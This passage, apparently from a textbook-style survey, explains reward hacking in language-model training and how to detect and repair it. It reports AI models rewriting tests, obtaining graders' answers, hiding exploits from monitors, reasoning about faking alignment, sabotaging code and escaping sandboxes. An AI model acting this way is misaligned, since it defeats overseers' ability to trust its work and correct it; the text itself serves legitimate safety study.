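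This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to errors or faults it should avoid. A rubric writer can easily list ten facts that belong in an answer about headaches, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement that might appear in one. The easiest way to score well is therefore to add more material.

Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have proved this cause. They ran each training configuration with only one random seed, and the panel members may share blind spots. Still, the panel's agreement with medical and science experts was about as high as the experts' agreement with one another, and the gap between 85.8% and 78.4% in opposite directions is very large.

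Researchers are studying several remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every step, so that the model never trains twice on the same list. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add known biases to a judge and observe when the model starts to exploit them. Leaving out criteria seems unlikely to help with faults that no criterion mentions. For those, the designer can add criteria that penalise errors and length, and regularly have someone compare whole answers without the rubric.

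### Whether the training adds abilities

R1-Zero's results suggested that a model trained on reward alone could discover new ways to reason. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

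The models trained with reward did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the one-attempt score on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score for 256 attempts steadily fell. The base models could already solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, improved the results at every number of attempts.

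Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems. On one set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They conclude that current methods make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and sometimes narrow the range of problems it can solve. They leave open whether much longer training, or tasks with many rounds of interaction, would change this.

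Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reproduced most of the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning by changing about 4% of a base model's tokens. They let the base model write its own answers to competition problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This raised the score from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. With 256 attempts, the base model with substitutions solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the gain in accuracy does not seem to require a loss of variety.

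In a result known as spurious rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have another cause.

Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards improved one model's maths scores. One explanation is that clipping favours answers the model already tends to give, and its habit of reasoning in the style of computer code happens to work well. Another is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly affects how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests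 that the prompt itself elicits useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

The effect was small or negative for Llama and OLMo 2 models and largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test, so it doesn't show that correct rewards are unnecessary. It does weaken any claim about a new reward that is based on one Qwen model and an old benchmark. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. To test a new reward more reliably, a designer can include a run with random rewards, test a second family of models and use problems published after the model's training data were collected.

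*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that the base model sets a limit, and claims that a suitable sequence of training tasks can take a model beyond it. Whether there is a limit also depends on what counts as an ability. A user who asks once gets little benefit from a solution that appears in one attempt out of 256, especially without a checker to pick it out. Gains in reliability also compound over long tasks. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 50% to 95% raises its chance of completing a ten-step task from about 0.1% to about 60%.

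Yue and colleagues' evidence seems strong for the models they tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters and mostly answered single questions. DeepSeek similarly argues that pretraining had exposed its base model to a large amount of reasoning, which let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and improve.

### What can be checked and what is wanted

Relying on automatic checks affects which tasks a model practises. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because their correctness is hard to determine, and used problems whose final answers a program could check. This training may indirectly help the model write proofs, but the reward did not measure the quality of proofs.

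Formal proof systems such as Lean can check every step of a proof, but only for the statement as written in the system's language. If a student asks for a proof about all whole numbers and the formal version accidentally covers only even ones, Lean will accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were trivially true or impossible to prove.

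Designers sometimes have to accept a lower score to get another quality they want. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, measured by the proportion of words in that language. This slightly reduced R1's performance on the tests, but people found the reasoning easier to read. DeepSeek had no reliable reward signal for tasks such as writing, so it relied on human-annotated examples and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

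The same division of labour can work within a single task. For a program that calculates wages, tests can check the totals for hundreds of employees, including the awkward cases of overtime and unpaid leave. They can't show whether other programmers will understand the code, or whether the company has misread the employment law the tests are based on. Programmers and lawyers have to check these things, however much the model is trained on the tests.

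## Finding out whether a reward is being exploited

A program for calculating wages may pass every test because its calculations are right, or because the model that wrote it also rewrote the tests. Rewriting the tests is reward hacking, but it earns the same reward as writing a correct program, so a designer needs evidence other than the reward to detect it.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to appear more selective. A high rejection rate can be a sign of a good university, but raising it this way doesn't make the university better.

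### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let V₁ and V₂ be a policy's average returns under two rewards, such as a proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises one return and lowers the other.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), and its owner values each clean room at 1 point. A reward that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because the robot can never increase its reward by switching to a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the reward from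 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1.

Even the first reward becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but earns no reward. Cleaning only the attic, on a random half of days, is worth 0.5 on average and earns an average reward of 0.5, so the robot can earn more by doing what the owner values less.

The paper's main theorem covers all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random. Over this set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically.

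To see why, suppose three policies have true returns of 0, 5 and 10 and proxy returns of 0, 8 and 10. Their order is the same under both rewards. Now let the agent follow the best policy in a random 60% of episodes and the worst in the other 40%. This mixture has an average return of 6 under both rewards. Switching from the mixture to the middle policy raises the proxy return from 6 to 8 but lowers the true return from 6 to 5. Such a mixture exists whenever a policy's position between the worst and the best differs between the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for policies that randomise separately at each step, and that considering only policies close to the best proxy return doesn't avoid it.

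This means that almost any proxy could be exploited, but not that training will find the exploit. The definition ignores how likely a change of policy is and how much harm it does. It also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which are mostly harmless. As the paper points out, an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, a useful unhackable proxy exists. The paper therefore recommends limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

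*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition is too restrictive and that a better one should apply only to reasonable proxies and set a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting definition, which starts with a reference policy, such as the model before reward training, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. This definition is easier to apply because a designer can compare the trained model with the one it started from. But a model can pass this comparison and still be worse than it was halfway through training.

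### Over-optimisation curves

Over-optimisation is training on a proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving and starts to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels.

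They then optimised language models against each proxy, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell. They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gain in true score closely followed

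d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is d − 0.25d². Its derivative, 1 − 0.5d, is zero at d = 2, where the true score peaks.

| Distance d | Answers sampled, n | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is therefore no better than choosing from six, and at d = 4 the gain falls to zero. With this formula, the gain always reaches zero at twice the distance of the peak.

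Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000. A different formula, d(α − β ln d), fitted reinforcement learning better. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method may not suit the other. Larger proxies and more data gave higher true scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model.

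Random error in the proxy doesn't fully explain the fall in true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer whose proxy score is one point higher then has a true score half a point higher on average, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different form or something else also contributes. One plausible cause is that optimisation finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy makes larger errors on them.

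Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

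A designer also needs to know how far a given amount of data can support optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified mathematical model of this. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K and the proxy was trained on M comparisons, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(K, ln M)).

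The KL limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a designer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to provide the true score, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns but, for that proxy, not of the exact square-root form. They located each peak by looking at the true score, which a designer can't do without a second measure.

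### Sudden changes as agents become more capable

The true reward can also collapse suddenly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of different abilities on each reward, mainly by varying the network's size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. More capable agents did worse on the true reward with five of the nine faulty rewards. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of ability.

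In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller neural networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger ones stopped the cars on the slip road, which can raise the average speed. For example, suppose 20 cars on the motorway slow to 25 metres per second to let in one car travelling at 20. The average speed is 24.8. If the merging car stops instead and the others travel at 28, the average rises to 26.7, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

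The proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, so a high correlation before training doesn't mean a reward is safe. A good result with a small agent doesn't mean that either. But greater ability didn't always cause harm. In the Atari game, one reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, and more skilful agents also scored more points under the game's own rules.

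### Exploits by language models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported similar behaviour in language models from several developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, gave the models tasks in software development and AI research. Some models modified the tests or the scoring code, and others obtained the reference answer that the grader used to check their work. Unclear instructions seem an unlikely explanation, because METR had already tried the tasks on people and AI agents. When asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them and showed that they understood what users wanted.

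Telling a model not to cheat may not work either. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with an added request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request didn't prevent the hacking. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a small comparison of five models released in 2024 and 2025, found that OpenAI's o3 exploited its tasks most, often after being told not to. Claude Opus 4 exploited them less than the older Claude 3.7, so newer models weren't always worse.

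According to MIRI, which cites OpenAI's account, one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and their answers then became training data for new models, which learned to do the same.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed an exploit developing during training. They gave two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, programming problems, awarding 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. They allowed the models' code to overwrite the test function but never prompted the models to do so.

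In roughly the first 10 training steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts but failed, because the new tests still contained checks that their own solutions couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then went back to rewriting tests and succeeded, this time by printing results without checking them. The researchers saw this pattern in both models with all five random seeds. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems and Llama 78.9%.

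Rewards for honest solutions seem to have been too rare to keep the models from rewriting tests. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, test rewriting returned sooner. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but the weaker Llama model still went back to rewriting tests.

Other researchers opened a similar loophole for Qwen3-4B. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. In every run without a countermeasure, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the evaluation problems. The researchers deliberately left the loophole open in both experiments, so the results show how quickly a small model can learn an exploit, but not how often deployed models use one.

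### Four checks, in order

A good first step is to compare the training reward with a held-out measure, which is a score of the model's work that never affects its training. For the wages program, this could be a second set of tests that the model can't read or change. For written answers, it could be regular ratings by specialists. If the training reward keeps rising while the held-out measure levels off or falls, the model may be exploiting the reward. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons is a poor held-out measure because it probably shares the first one's errors.

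In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) demonstrated this check in small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wanted. In one, agents could take a shortcut through a hazardous area. The visible reward penalised this only when a supervisor was present, while the hidden score always did. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. Training Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward raised that reward, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell.

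Some of the gap in the untrained models may come from misunderstanding, because the prompts didn't state the goal. In a boat race, telling one Qwen3 model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. But another Qwen3 model, which reasons before acting, scored 48.4 without that instruction.

The next step is to read the episodes with the highest rewards and those where the reward and the held-out measure disagree most. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward, much like the agent in CoastRunners. Its written reasoning included a remark that it had been going back and forth, but it continued.

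Reading episodes can also reveal that a good score is an accident. The reasoning Qwen3 model scored 41.3, about the maximum, on a test of whether an agent lets people interrupt it. But in the episodes, the model had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it. It might have behaved quite differently if the square had looked different.

The third check uses tasks that nobody can solve honestly, such as a programming problem with a test that contradicts the written instructions. A solution that follows the instructions fails, so every pass should be investigated. If a model passes none of 100 such tasks, its true rate of exploiting them is probably below 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce at least one pass about 95% of the time. A model might reasonably treat the test as a correction to the instructions, so the prompt should specify which has priority. These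 tasks must not be used in training, because only an exploit could earn a reward on them.

Finally, repeating the training with several random seeds makes it easier to catch an exploit that appears in only some runs. In the Qwen3-4B experiments with countermeasures, most runs either avoided hacking or ended with a rate of about 40–60%, so an average could hide two very different outcomes. If an exploit appears in a third of runs, the chance of missing it is 67% with one run, 30% with three, and 13% with five.

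All four checks need repeating throughout training. A designer who tested Phi-4-mini only around step 20 would have seen test rewriting in decline.

### Repairing the environment

The most reliable response to a known exploit is to make it impossible. The table shows how Wu and Tang's two models behaved after different kinds of training. "Hacked" is the percentage of problems on which a model exploited the loophole when it could overwrite the tests, and "Solved" is the percentage it solved when it could not overwrite them.

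| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hacked | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole closed | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Loophole open, no countermeasure | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut signal suppressed while writing | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Reward reduced by shortcut signal | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

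Closing the loophole worked best by both measures. Models trained this way rarely overwrote the tests even when the researchers later allowed it. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to tests is generally simpler than their own method. They left the tests open to study hacking during training.

Their method, in the last row of the table, uses the model's internal activations. The researchers wrote pairs of sentences, one about taking an illegitimate shortcut and one about doing the job properly, and calculated the average difference between the activations for each type. They then measured how strongly the activations from each attempt at a problem pointed in that direction. In comparisons between a hacking attempt and a non-hacking one, the hacking attempt scored higher 97% of the time. Reducing the reward for high-scoring attempts worked better than suppressing the signal while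 the model wrote.

After repairing an environment, the designer should usually restart from a version of the model saved before the exploit appeared, because a model that has learned one exploit may try similar ones elsewhere. Adding easier problems can also help, as it did for Phi-4-mini, because the model then gets more rewards for genuine solutions.

### Penalties and monitors

If the designer can't close a loophole, a monitor can flag suspicious attempts and training can penalise them. Suppose passing the tests earns R and an exploit always passes. An honest attempt succeeds with probability p. The monitor flags a share q of exploits and a share f of honest attempts, and each flag costs P. An exploit then earns R − qP on average, and an honest attempt earns pR − fP. Honesty earns more when

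P > R(1 − p)/(q − f).

The denominator is J, the measure of a checker's accuracy from the previous section. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and the monitor flags 90% of exploits and 10% of honest attempts, the penalty has to be larger than the reward for passing. If the monitor instead flags 70% of exploits and 30% of honest attempts, the penalty has to be more than twice that reward. Harder problems lower the honest success rate p, so they need larger penalties, which fits Wu and Tang's finding that scarce honest rewards encourage hacking.

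The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B compared such penalties with screening, which leaves flagged attempts out of the update. They set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution and repeated each experiment three times. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

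Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. When the researchers made the perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time at random, one of the three runs with penalties still learned to hack. A monitor that read the model's activations was right only about 80% of the time, yet penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs, possibly because it detected early signs of an exploit. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training but caught roughly 85–95% of exploits. Penalties based on the judge gave some protection, but its many false alarms caused the models to learn less about programming. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs.

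The judge's penalties worked better than expected from the formula. This may be because exploits were very rare at first, so penalising the first few kept the model from practising them. Screening doesn't discourage an exploit, and it can leave so few attempts in an update that any exploit the monitor misses has a large effect.

A model can also learn to evade the monitor. For example, penalising what it writes in its visible reasoning can teach it to hide an exploit instead of giving it up. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one run, the model's answers became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. There were too few of these runs to establish why accuracy fell, but designers can guard against evasion by keeping a second monitor out of training.

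### KL limits and constrained updates

A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, may prevent exploits no better than stopping training early does. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty reduced how far the policy moved, but the true score at any given distance was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If stopping early is enough, the designer can save versions of the model throughout training and keep the one with the best held-out score.

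A KL penalty is also a weak defence against an exploit that takes only a few lines of code. Suppose that before training 0.1% of a model's answers overwrite the tests, and after training all of them do, with nothing else changed. The KL divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. With a coefficient of 0.001, as in Wu and Tang's experiments, the penalty is about 0.007 points, far less than the 3 points for passing. A coefficient large enough to stop the exploit would also prevent the model from learning an honest method that started out equally rare, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is good.

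In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead limit the direction of each update. They first train the model for a few steps on clean examples and find the main directions in which its parameters change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with mathematics problems that contained a loophole. The table gives the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole.

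| Method | Best during training | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Penalising large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Favouring flat minima | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Constrained updates, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Constrained updates, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Every run also had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but the first three methods' scores still fell to zero. All three had reached respectable scores first, so a designer with a held-out measure could have stopped training in time and kept most of the gains. Constrained updates raised the best score only slightly, from 0.505 to at most 0.541, but made it much less important when training stopped.

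This was a preliminary workshop study of one small model and one kind of loophole. With 5 or 10 directions, the models began using the exploit at about step 200, while with one direction the model had still not adopted it by step 400. The method also requires example solutions that are free of the exploit. If they contain it, its direction will be among those the designer trusts.

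## Checking what the trained system has learned to pursue

Several aims can earn the same reward in training, so even a reward with no loopholes doesn't determine what the trained system will do in a new situation. The robot that carried every mug to the sink had a correct reward and never exploited it. For testing purposes, a system pursues an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about as circumstances change. Testers can apply this definition without deciding whether a network has desires, by changing one thing about the situation and observing which outcome the system still brings about.

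A trained system could learn to pursue reward itself. It would then behave well wherever it expected a competent grader, which is where designers do most of their testing. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce such systems.

### Reward as reinforcement or as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. If a robot gets a reward for putting litter in a bin, training strengthens whatever in its network led it to do so, such as recognising litter and moving towards it. Turner claims that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He also thinks that treating a reward as a utility function is usually a mistake.

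The policy-gradient update illustrates his point, because the return affects only the size and sign of each change to the policy. For example, the parcel robot learned to prefer the lift although its policy never received the reward as an input. That policy had only one parameter, so it could hardly represent a reward, let alone pursue one. An agent also gets no reinforcement for actions it never tries, so training won't directly strengthen a way of tampering with the grader that the agent never tried.

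Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach the opposite conclusion about very capable agents in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. In their thought experiment, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is whatever number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

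A planner that maximises expected reward would usually try this. Suppose the box normally shows 0.6, γ is 0.99, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10%. If the card works, it adds 0.4 per step for ever, a discounted total of 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40. The test is worth about 4 on average, and if it fails, the agent loses at most one step's reward of 0.6. After a success, the agent's best plan is to keep control of the camera and stop anyone from interfering, which is why Cohen and colleagues expect catastrophic consequences.

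The disagreement is about what kind of agent training produces. The card experiment assumes an agent that already chooses actions by predicting reward. Turner accepts that his argument doesn't cover agents programmed to choose this way, but he denies that reinforcing a network's behaviour will generally make it do so.

Language models complicate Turner's argument because they learn about graders, reward models and tests from text before any reward training starts. *Demand characteristics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a model can use this knowledge to reason about what a task is meant to test. If that reasoning produces high-scoring answers, training strengthens it, and the same process Turner describes could then produce a system that pursues reward.

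The table shows where the predictions differ.

| Change | If training only strengthened habits | If the system pursues reward |
|---|---|---|
| Something that always accompanied success moves elsewhere | It follows the familiar cue | It follows the reward, if it can tell where that is |
| It learns that the grader's preferences have reversed | It mostly carries on as before | It reverses its behaviour |
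| Nothing suggests that a grader is present | Its habits persist | Its misconduct stops or becomes unpredictable |
| It gets a new opportunity to alter its own score | It usually ignores the opportunity | It takes the opportunity if success seems likely |

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites this as a famous case of a model that produced the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

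The reward was correct in every training level, so this was goal misgeneralisation, not reward hacking. Running to the right end of the level and seeking the coin both earned a reward of 1 per level. Running right was probably easier to learn because it doesn't require recognising a coin. Goal misgeneralisation is the same problem as shortcut learning in a classifier, except that the agent keeps its skills and uses them to reach the wrong place.

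More varied training gives an agent that seeks the coin a higher reward than one that always runs right. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in 10% of levels, and the agent that always runs right misses it in half of those, that agent earns an average of 0.95 and the coin-seeker earns 1. Training can then favour seeking the coin, though the difference in reward is small and the agent has to find the coin by chance often enough to learn from it.

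Even after the test, the agent might be aiming for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. A designer would need levels that end on the left to find out which. In general, the designer has to list the things that always accompanied success in training and separate them one at a time, and anything missing from the list stays untested.

The CoinRun result supports Turner's view that an agent can learn to pursue something other than its reward. An agent that pursued reward, and understood where it came from, would have gone to the coin. But a small network that has seen only one video game can't reason about a grader, so the result gives little evidence about systems that can.

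### Misconduct that spreads from reward hacking

Training can also change behaviour that the reward never measured. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in 2025, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples were all about code, but they apparently strengthened a more general tendency to do harm.

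MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked whether ordinary reward hacking could have the same effect. They gave a pretrained model extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reward on exploitable tasks from earlier Claude training runs. Nobody trained the model to deceive people. According to MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025), misconduct on other tests rose when the model learned to hack. When asked to work on the research project's code, it deliberately weakened that code in 12% of trials. In 50% of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned.

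*Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, which quotes the paper's abstract, describes a model that behaved well in chat-like tests after ordinary safety training on human preferences but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A designer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was fixed. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the reward hacking.

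The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The experiments used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, with programming problems that allowed three known exploits. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention them, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them.

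All four models learned to hack under most settings when the description was in the prompt. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from the four Olmo runs that used only the documents.

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Test of framing a colleague | Test of disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
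| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, run 1 | 12.8 | 65.0 | 4.0 |
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, run 2 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, run 1 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| Olmo, 32 billion parameters, run 2 | 5.7 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Most of the highest average, which came from the first run, is due to the test of framing a colleague. The run averaged only 2.4% over the other five tests, which is too low to suggest a general turn to misconduct. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when the researchers ran the same training with the exploits disabled, so hacking may not explain its whole increase. The evidence is clearer for the larger model, whose average rose significantly above that of the version trained without exploits.

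The synthetic documents may have caused some of the misalignment themselves. In two of the four models, the misalignment score rose after training on the documents and before any training with reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such rise. A designer would filter the text if training on documents about cheating caused the problem, but would repair the environments if rewarding the model for cheating did.

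Golechha and colleagues describe their results as inconsistent emergent misalignment. They used a stricter judge, which counted only clear cases such as deliberate harm or power-seeking and ignored confused answers, so their misalignment rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. The two studies show that hacking can lead to other misconduct, but not that it reliably does.

### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

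Anthropic ran a larger experiment in 2026, after reviewing its own training environments. The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) reports in *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* that the company froze changes to these environments for about a month in April and found reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10% of them. To see what such faults could do, Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 real environments that they knew or judged to be exploitable. They published the results in August as *Training a misaligned reward seeker*.

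In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems, altered its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring to complete a task. Both the same model before this training and Anthropic's released models behaved less dangerously.

But the misconduct was more limited than that of Evans and colleagues' model. On tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, this model did no worse than ordinary Opus, according to Astral Codex Ten. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. They found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current episode.

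This is hard to explain as a general habit of misconduct, because adding a grader changed the model's answer to the same kind of request. The model may be pursuing reward within an episode, or it may have a narrower habit of doing whatever scores well when it recognises a graded task, since it was trained only on graded tasks. To separate these two explanations, researchers have to keep the grader present and change what the model believes the grader wants.

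Anthropic deliberately chose its worst environments, so we can't infer from the experiment how a normal training run would turn out. According to ITmedia, the company also doesn't regard reward hacking as the only cause of misalignment. The result is still a reason for caution about testing, because this model would have looked safe on a standard set of ungraded safety questions.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

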